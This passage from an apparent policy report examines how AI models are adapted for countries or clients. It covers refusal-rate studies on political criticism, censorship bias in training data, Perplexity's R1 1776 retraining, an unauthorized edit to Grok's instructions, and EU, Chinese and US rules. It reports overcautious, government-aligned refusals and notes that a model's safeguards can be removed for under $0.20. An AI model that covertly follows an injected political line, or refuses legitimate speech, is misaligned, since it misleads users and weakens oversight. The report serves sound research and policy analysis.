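| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
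| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

*Share of requests for critical flyers and limericks refused, for the eight models with both figures in the Board's text.*

Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the King of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Its stated reason was sometimes that it did not make such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

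The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, mainly to servers in the United States, and switched off the cloud companies' optional content filters. A filter for users in Thailand therefore can't explain the result. The cause must lie in the models or in how the cloud companies served them, but the Board could not separate the effects of training data, later training and deliberate policy.

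Concern for users' safety could explain some of it. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, their reasoning mentioned risk in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for permissive countries. A flyer against the Thai king is legal in Brisbane but could send someone in Bangkok to prison.

Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which doesn't fit a simple link between local law and refusal. Some models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, whichever government the user wants to criticise.

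The gap appears only in requests for flyers and limericks. Models refused about 41 per cent of requests for opinions for both groups of countries, and nearly all requests involving violence. The averages of 34 and 14 per cent come from just two kinds of request and ten hand-picked places, so they are not estimates for political speech in general. Fortune (2026) notes that neither this study nor the experiment that trained Llama on state media shows deliberate action by Beijing.

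### Divergence and convergence

Restrictions can spread through training data without anyone planning it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt put identical questions to popular models in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Using a classifier that could tell censored from uncensored text with 91 per cent accuracy, they found signs of censorship bias in every model. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Traditional characters, it described oppression and camps, but in Simplified characters it mentioned only some tension with the Han majority.

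The researchers also checked Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training, and found material from 325 of the 326 websites they searched for that follow Chinese information controls. An American company's model could therefore pick up the effects of Chinese censorship just by being trained on the public web.

In these tests, answers about Chinese politics depend heavily on where the developer is based, as the gap between 86 and 23 per cent in Liu and colleagues' experiment shows. They also depend on the user's language or script, so two people can get different accounts from the same copy of a model. But when users ask for help criticising restrictive governments, some American models behave much like Chinese ones. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro each refused 30 per cent of those requests, the same share as DeepSeek-R1.

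The evidence for fragmentation is stronger, because several teams found it with different questions and models. The evidence for convergence comes from fewer studies, each capturing a single moment, so it is unclear whether the restrictions are spreading or receding. The restrictions are not inevitable, since Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the Board's requests for flyers and limericks. For a deployer choosing a parent model, the developer's nationality helps predict problems with answers about China but is a poor guide to answers on other topics. An Australian group that builds on Llama 4 Maverick to avoid Chinese censorship would still have a model that refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping.

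## Reported cases of models adapted for one country or client

### The case for local adaptation

Very few countries can train a leading AI model. The rest can use a foreign model unchanged, adapt one, or go without. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that adaptation is how most countries will get AI that speaks their language, respects their laws and reflects their customs. According to OpenAI, governments keep asking for "sovereign" AI that they can help build, and they aren't satisfied with a translated version of the global product.

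Much of this adaptation is practical. An answer about tenants' rights or school exams that is correct in Ohio may be wrong in Estonia. Other differences concern values, such as what adults owe their elderly parents. People disagree about this, and a model asked about it has to answer somehow. If nobody adapts the model, its answers will reflect the choices of the company that trained it, and it is hard to see why a few firms in California or Hangzhou should settle such questions for everyone. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the similar point that open-weight models can be a source of soft power because they tend to carry their developers' values abroad.

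Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI models serve people with different values. In a 2024 paper, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could do this: present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers that match the spread of opinion in some population. A country-specific version usually adopts one perspective for all its users, so it matters who chose it. A user who asks for a Catholic or a libertarian view knows which view they are getting, but a user whose government chose the view may not.

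The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* raises the main objection to country versions, which is that localisation could mean following a government's preferences rather than protecting universal rights. It asks whether ChatGPT would give the same information about women's rights or political dissent in every country. The argument for local adaptation is strongest where citizens have some say in how the model is adapted. It is much weaker where the government alone decides what counts as "local values", because citizens who disagree with the government also hold local values.

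### OpenAI's rules for country versions

OpenAI (2025) offered "customized ChatGPT to citizens" when it launched its OpenAI for Countries programme that May. It presented the programme as a democratic alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. The February 2026 policy sets out what a partner country can change.

OpenAI says it won't allow any deployment of its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which should protect content such as drug warnings. Localisation may change these products' language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

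The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, exempted legal compliance from its limits on localisation. In the February policy, OpenAI also expects that laws will sometimes require ChatGPT to leave things out. The company promises to mark each omission in the answer itself, stating what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It also promises to mark any information it adds.

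These commitments are stricter than those most modifiers make, but they leave three gaps. A government that can pass laws at will can turn almost any preference into a legal requirement. Permission to change a model's tone could also allow changes to its values. The promise of notices covers consumer products, so it may not apply to a version built for a government's own staff.

### The Estonian student pilot

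OpenAI's most fully described country version is an app for upper secondary students in Estonia. It is part of AI Leap, a national programme that the education ministry and private companies fund jointly. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written with AI assistance, describes how the app differs from ordinary ChatGPT. When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ChatGPT just writes it. The app also keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

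Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the programme continuously tests the app against them. The app can also recognise warning signs in a conversation and direct the student to Estonian support services. Here, local adaptation added knowledge that helps protect students, since a helpline in another country would be of little use to them.

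OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes the app as a version of ChatGPT with prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture. This suggests that the changes are mainly to the written instructions, which are the easiest kind of change to read and reverse.

Students got access in late January 2026, after Estonia changed the law to allow AI applications in formal teaching. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its education product "reaches" more than 20,000 Estonian students. The education minister gave a lower figure that month, saying that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using it (Fintech Baltic, 2026). Nobody yet knows whether it helps them learn. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial, and Apolitical expected results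 before the end of 2026.

Estonia is an easy test of the localisation policy, because nobody has reported that its government wanted anything political left out.

### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that the company was building a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group (*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Unnamed sources said the version would take account of the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

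OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the government would use this version, which Semafor describes as fine-tuned. According to one anonymous source, the client hoped it would follow a political line, but OpenAI may have refused. Everyone else in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. Semafor gave the hypothetical example of a user who asks about gay rights and gets a message that the request breaks the law in their country.

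The notices would therefore go to the general public, while officials used the version more likely to have a political slant. If officials use the chatbot to draft letters or summarise complaints, its slant could reach citizens who never see the chatbot or any notice, even though the officials themselves presumably know their government's views.

OpenAI's work with the UAE has grown since then. The country joined the first group in OpenAI's education programme, along with Estonia, Kazakhstan, Jordan and others. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed several agreements with OpenAI after the emirate's crown prince met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) lists four,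 covering government services, energy, investment and education. In Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), a senior official said the partnership began early that year, about the time of the Semafor report. It is unclear whether the tailored ChatGPT is part of these deals or has been finished.

### Whether anyone has checked the promise

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested its notices. The closest thing to such a test is the Oversight Board's study of political speech, but it used requests sent from Australia to general-purpose models, so it couldn't show what a user in Abu Dhabi sees. GPT-5.2's refusal rates were similar for restrictive and permissive governments, which is mildly reassuring about the global model but provides little evidence about local versions.

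The Board also recommends broader notice than OpenAI has promised. It wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has shaped an answer, and to name the country. OpenAI's promise about omissions covers only legal requirements. If OpenAI removed a subject because an official informally asked it to, it would break its own rule about the balance of facts, but its promise wouldn't require it to tell users.

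Researchers could test the consumer version by asking the same questions from inside and outside a country and looking for omissions that carry no notice. This would be harder than the work on Twitter, where each withheld post carried a mark that software could find and count. A chatbot's notice appears only when someone asks a question that triggers it, and OpenAI's policy doesn't mention publishing totals. Outsiders can't test the government version unless someone gives them access.

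Such tests are becoming more necessary as the programme grows. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to support AI in public administration, though the announcement concerns training and adoption rather than a version of ChatGPT adapted for Chile.

### R1 1776: retraining a censored model to answer

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. One of Perplexity's complaints was that R1's behaviour on questions about an invasion of Taiwan made it less useful for finance, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*.

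Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 subjects that are censored in China, then built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. It used the classifier to pick 40,000 prompts on these subjects from those its users had permitted it to use, removed any with personal information, and prepared factual answers with written-out reasoning in R1's style. It then fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers.

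The company tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts, with people and AI models as judges. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the judges rated all of the model's answers uncensored, whereas the original R1 had censored about 85 per cent. Scores on four tests of language and mathematics hardly changed. The largest difference was a fall from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition.

Censorship rates depend heavily on the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73 per cent of Perplexity's prompts but only 13 per cent of those that Naseh and colleagues collected. Perplexity chose both the training subjects and the test, so a good score is unsurprising.

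Two independent teams examined R1 1776. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss, without starting from a list of suspected ones. On Tulu 3, whose developers have published the subjects it was trained to refuse, the program found more than 80 per cent of them. The team then ran the program on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776.

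At full precision, the model discussed the Tiananmen protests and other sensitive subjects. But a compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits, refused to discuss ten groups of subjects, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, possibly because fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly and rounding can undo some of the changes.

Perplexity's own hosted service had the same problem. An engineer there confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the compressed one. Some customers were therefore paying for an uncensored model but getting one that still refused. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

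This matters beyond Perplexity because many people run compressed copies. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page on Hugging Face lists 12 compressed versions of the full-sized model and 11 further fine-tunes. Rager and colleagues tested only the smaller model, so these copies may behave differently, and a deployer would have to test the file it uses to find out.

Naseh and colleagues also checked accuracy. For 600 of their prompts, they used GPT-4.1 and o3 to compare R1 1776's answers with answers they had obtained from the original R1 despite its censorship. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

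Both AI judges tended toward the same preference, which counts against Perplexity's description of its model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". However, AI judges make mistakes, and a preference for one answer doesn't show how many errors the other contains. Users have little reason to check a fluent account of a dissident's life when it comes from a model advertised as uncensored.

### The change to Grok's instructions

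Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' questions on X. On 14 May 2025 it began telling people about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Users noticed the irrelevant answers, which continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI's explanation appears in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI never disclosed who it was or how they did it, as noted in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.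 Grok itself told users that its instructions were to accept the genocide story as real and bring it up even when it was irrelevant. That fits what happened, though a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

This was a careless value edit to a hosted model. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the result, and many of them might have taken it for Grok's usual answer. xAI had given the same explanation for a similar change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

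The company responded by publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can read a political rule in the published instructions instead of inferring it from Grok's answers. But they can't verify that the service runs the published text, and the text doesn't show whether the weights have been changed. Published instructions can also still be bad. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had to undo other changes to them.

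### A filter that reads the deployer's rules

Deployers can customise a system while keeping the rule readable by using OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight filter that applies their written policy. The filter only classifies text, and the deployer decides whether to block it, send it to a person or let it through.

An auditor has to test an older filter with many examples to learn what it forbids. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the auditor can ask for the policy, read it, and run the same public model on the same text to see whether the verdicts match. If the deployer changes the policy, the auditor can compare the old and new versions line by line.

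In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-safeguard had to judge each text under several policies at once and counted as correct only if it got every one right. It did better on this than GPT-5, a much larger model, but slightly worse on ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on everything. The company uses a similar tool internally, mainly on material that faster filters have flagged. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of the computing for some recent launches.

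The gpt-oss-safeguard filter judges text without rewriting it, so it can block an answer about contraception but can't teach a model Estonian, and it is poorly suited to editing a model's values. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) advises against using it as the chatbot itself. The filter might also be useful to a censor. Chinese companies have had to turn phrases such as "the nation's image" into lists of forbidden words, but this filter could apply the phrase directly. People could then read the rule, but only if the deployer showed it to them.

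### How the cases came to light

| Case | Who wanted the change | What changed | What outsiders can examine | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian student app | Estonia's national AI programme | Mainly instructions | Published descriptions and students' experience | The partners announced it |
| UAE government version | The UAE, with G42 | Fine-tuning, possibly with a political line | Nothing so far | Semafor's sources, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
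| R1 1776 | Perplexity | The weights | Both the variant and its parent | Perplexity announced it |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone xAI did not name | Instructions | The instructions xAI published afterwards | Users noticed irrelevant answers |

The UAE version and R1 1776 both involve fine-tuning, and they differ most in what outsiders can check. Perplexity published R1 1776's weights, so researchers could find faults that the company's own test had missed. OpenAI has published more rules than Perplexity did, but outsiders can't yet check whether the UAE version follows them.

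Four publicised cases are almost no evidence of how common such changes are. Two became known because the organisations behind them wanted attention, one because people talked to a reporter, and one because the edit was clumsy. A competent edit that its makers kept quiet about would not have been discovered in any of these ways. Three of the four also involve hosted models, where there is at least a company to ask about what happened. The Japanese and Malaysian chatbots that Colville and colleagues tested may be more typical of open-weight variants, since their inherited slant was found only because researchers looked for it.

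## Legal and economic analysis of who answers for an edited model

Three parties play a role in any answer from R1 1776: DeepSeek, which developed the original model; Perplexity, which retrained it; and whoever runs the copy. If an error by such a modified model harms someone, a court or regulator has to decide which of them is responsible. The European Union has the most detailed rules on this, and for general-purpose models they depend mainly on how much computing power the modifier used.

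### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and offers it in the EU under their own name. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

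The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the parent model.

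Someone who doesn't know the parent model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the parent poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. An earlier draft proposed a fixed figure of about 3 × 10²¹, according to mhc.ie's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the parent model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

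### A worked example

For ordinary language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, which are roughly two to process the token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold for anyone who modifies it is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The table also includes the estimate for PISCES, the concept-erasure method, on a Llama model of this size.

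| Change to the model | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one concept with PISCES | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 220 million times less |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times less |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | at the threshold |

In its examples, the Commission assumes that an H100 graphics card runs at half its peak speed. At that speed and a price of $3 an hour, the fine-tuning costs about 80 cents, while reaching the threshold costs about $400,000.

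P appears in the estimates for both the parent and the modification, so it cancels out. A modifier who retrains a whole model therefore crosses the line only by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, and very few do. Llemma, the mathematics model, was made by training Llama 2 further, on about 35 per cent as many tokens as Llama 2's original training used. But Meta did most of that further training itself, when it made an intermediate model for writing code, so Llemma's developers stayed well below a third.

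Even the draft's lower figure would have made little difference, because someone would have had to train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 62 billion tokens to reach it.

### For and against counting compute

A modifier can work out before starting, with one multiplication and no testing, whether a change will cross the threshold. This matters because many people publish variants, and most of them don't have lawyers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rule is meant to keep most fine-tuning free of provider duties. A hospital that teaches a model its abbreviations, for example, has no duties to the Commission. Because the threshold is relative, it also applies equally to people who modify small models and people who modify large ones.

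The test also suits some of the duties it triggers. The copyright policy and the data summary both concern data, and training on trillions of tokens involves a lot of new data.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove safeguards, take so little computing that they fall below any such threshold. He cites Qi and colleagues, who compromised a model's safeguards for less than $0.20. Afdideh and colleagues report a similar objection from Hacker and Holweg, who argue that the threshold may miss knowledge editing and activation steering. The rule could therefore apply to a university that trains a model on a large collection of Finnish text but not to someone who removes the model's drug warnings.

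The Commission could reply that compute is only an indicator of the underlying standard, which is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Stripping the safeguards from one of the most capable models arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal. On that reading, the person who did it would be a provider however little compute they used. But the Commission also tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third compute threshold, and a modifier could fairly rely on that. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

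A behavioural test would have problems too, because regulators would have to choose the questions and the result would depend heavily on their choice. The fine-tuned Llama, for example, looked safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who writes a data summary. The better criticism is that neither it nor any companion rule requires someone who makes a small but consequential edit to tell anyone.

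A company can become a model's provider in one other way, by building the model into a product for the EU even though the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may use it. This applies regardless of how much the company retrains the model.

### High-risk uses

The AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment tools, separately from the models inside them. Systems used for certain purposes, including hiring, education and law enforcement, count as high-risk and must pass a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements.

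According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, someone other than the original provider takes over the provider's duties in three situations, none of which depends on compute: they put their own name on a high-risk system, make a "substantial modification" to one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose supporters include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) concludes that a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it writes only a prompt. Schnurr considers it unclear whether the same applies when staff rank the applicants themselves but use the chatbot to summarise CVs, or when university teachers use a chatbot to draft model answers and then grade by hand.

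A modification to a high-risk system is substantial if the first provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr's list of changes that might qualify includes fine-tuning, unlearning, new instructions and altered filters, so it covers all four places where a deployer can change a model. How broadly the provider writes the assessment matters a great deal, because a change foreseen there doesn't count as substantial. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no such assessment to compare against.

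Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk score feeds into other systems. An approved update to the first system could make an unchanged later system less accurate. An edited model in such a chain could have the same effect.

This part of the Act classifies systems by their purpose, and many worrying edits don't change that purpose. The school's homework chatbot probably isn't high-risk, because the education category covers matters such as admissions and grading. Nor is the ministry's chatbot, unless the ministry intends it to influence how people vote.

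The rules also don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then.

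### What the 2026 amendments changed

The same regulation strengthened the original provider's duty to help whoever takes over as provider. The original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

A separate clause requires companies that supply models or other components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators meant to bring general-purpose model providers under these duties and make breaches punishable, and the final text does both. Free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, but general-purpose models are not. Taken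 literally, the clause might require a developer such as Alibaba to have an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded copy of Qwen. That seems unworkable, because it would include firms Alibaba has never heard of.

The amendments also ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and divides responsibility in a new way between those who offer a system and those who use it. It is illegal to offer a system built to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". It is also illegal to use any system for this purpose.

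The developer therefore answers for what people can get from the model more or less as released. Whether the developer also answers for edited versions depends on what "significant" means. If it refers to effort, an edit that takes minutes may not qualify, and the developer of an open-weight model could be answerable for variants that others can easily make. If it refers to the effect on the model, the same edit would shift responsibility to the modifier. The European Parliament and Council add that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer distributes the system, and they cite open-source release as an example, which suggests some leniency.

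Gomes points to a different route for someone who has already suffered harm, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as if they had made it. A patient injured by an edited medical chatbot could sue on this basis. But the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a slanted account of pension reform.

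### China and the United States

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover anyone who offers generated content to the public in China, regardless of who made the model, and exempt purely internal use. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion or damages the nation's image. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

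A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis for a national standard, turned these phrases into tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. So a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every political question. The model has to give acceptable answers, which in practice means editing its values as well as making it refuse some questions.

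These rules also limit edits, so Perplexity could not lawfully offer R1 1776 as a public chatbot in China. The rules don't cover a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model, but the model it gets includes any edits the developer made to comply with them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Chae and colleagues note, which is about 140 times the compute of the model in the worked example. Developers of such models must publish a basic report on each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The law counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards the total, but someone who downloads a very large model and spends a few dollars editing it has not done the training that would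 make them a "frontier developer". SB 53 does not restrict or require ordinary local edits.

US federal procurement rules address a model's values directly. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and in December the White House budget office issued guidance on contracts. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system's instructions and test results, and agencies are to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

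That exception for visible judgements is the closest any of these rules comes to a ban on hidden value edits. The order requires neutrality, but its main example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", so it also favours one side of a political dispute. If an agency considers a vendor's model biased, the vendor may have to retrain it. An auditor who sees only instructions and test results would struggle to tell whether the new version was more neutral or just slanted differently.

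| Rules | Whom they cover | Limits on edits | Demand for edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Modifiers above one third of the parent's compute; providers of high-risk systems | Mostly documentation and testing, plus a few outright bans | Safeguards against sexual images of real people and child abuse material |
| China's interim measures | Public services in China | Political restrictions must stay in place | Yes, on both refusals and answers |
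| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | None on small modifiers | None |
| US federal procurement | Companies selling language models to agencies | Hidden partisan judgements | Possibly, if an agency finds a model biased |

A company that wanted to offer a Qwen variant to both the Chinese public and US agencies would probably need two versions, so the law is one cause of fragmentation.

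### Licences and use policies

Developers can try to control edits by private agreement. Many publish a use policy that forbids purposes such as fraud or weapons development. But most of the popular models that Chae and colleagues studied carry permissive open-source software licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose.

Alibaba releases most Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence and publishes a separate usage policy that conflicts with it. Chae and colleagues explain that the licence grants broad rights to everyone, lists every condition for passing the work on, and doesn't require the recipient to accept anything. It doesn't accommodate a rule against using the model for a particular purpose. The official definition of open source goes further and forbids approved licences from discriminating between fields of use. A modifier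 who broke Alibaba's policy could therefore answer that the licence allowed it.

A policy might still bind people as a contract, but contracts require consent. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure users notice them. Someone who downloads a Qwen model from a third party's page may never have seen Alibaba's policy.

Even a well-drafted licence may be hard to enforce. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which makes copying illegal without permission. Chae and colleagues think model weights probably don't qualify for copyright because no human wrote them, though no court has settled the question. If weights don't qualify, someone who ignores the licence may not be infringing any copyright. A developer with a valid claim would still have to find the person who modified the model.

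Some developers therefore write their own licences. Meta's Llama licence includes its use policy, which at least removes the contradiction. The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason not to do this, because it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from the duty to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a licence isn't free and open-source if it bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A licence with narrow safety restrictions can still qualify if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

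The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already makes it transparent. This is only partly true for people who modify the model. An auditor can use the weights to compare a variant with its parent, but the weights don't show how the developer tested the parent or where the parent's safeguards fail. A clinic building on an open model may need that information more than a customer of a hosted model, who can at least ask the company.

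### How a duty on one party changes another's effort

Governments often prefer to regulate the final use of a technology because that is where the harm occurs. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari used game theory to study how such regulation affects the upstream developer in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

Laufer and his colleagues analyzed a game between a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's model. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist adds to both. The companies have agreed beforehand how to split the revenue, which rises with safety and performance. They found that a weak standard imposed only on the specialist can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no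 standard.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Leave out performance, and suppose that each unit of safety in the product brings in $8 million, which the companies split equally. If the developer contributes g units at a cost of g² million dollars, and the specialist d units at a cost of d² million, the developer's profit in millions is:

4(g + d) − g²

The formula for the specialist's profit is the same, with d² in place of g². Without regulation, each company maximizes its profit by contributing 2 units of safety. The product then has 4 units, and each company earns $16 million − $4 million = $12 million.

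Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 3.5 units of safety, which is below the 4 the companies already provided. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 3.5. The developer then earns 4 × 3.5 = $14 million, more than before. The specialist earns 14 − 12.25 = $1.75 million, which is still better than leaving the market, so the rule lowers safety from 4 units to 3.5.

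A stricter rule avoids the fall. Requiring the specialist to deliver 5 units raises safety to 5, but the specialist does about nine-tenths of the work for no profit. Requiring 2.5 units from each company also raises safety to 5, and each earns 20 − 6.25 = $13.75 million, more than with no rule. Each company had been investing too little because half the benefit went to the other, and the rule commits both to doing more. Laufer and his colleagues also find in their fuller game that well-chosen standards for both parties can leave both better off.

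The result depends on assumptions that fit open-weight models only in part. In the game, the developer and the specialist share revenue, whereas Alibaba earns nothing directly when a stranger fine-tunes Qwen. Without shared revenue, a developer's safety effort must come from its reputation, its own hosted service or its legal duties, and a rule for modifiers would affect that effort less predictably. The regulator is also assumed to measure safety and punish every breach, which is optimistic because auditors find narrow edits hard to detect. Finally, both companies in the game want a safe product because it sells, so the game doesn't describe fraudsters or censors at all.

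*Fine-Tuning Games* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, helps explain the ordinary case. It models only performance and finds that specialists contribute, free-ride on the developer's work or stay out of the market, depending on their costs and revenue. A rule that raises those costs could push small, well-meaning specialists out of the market.

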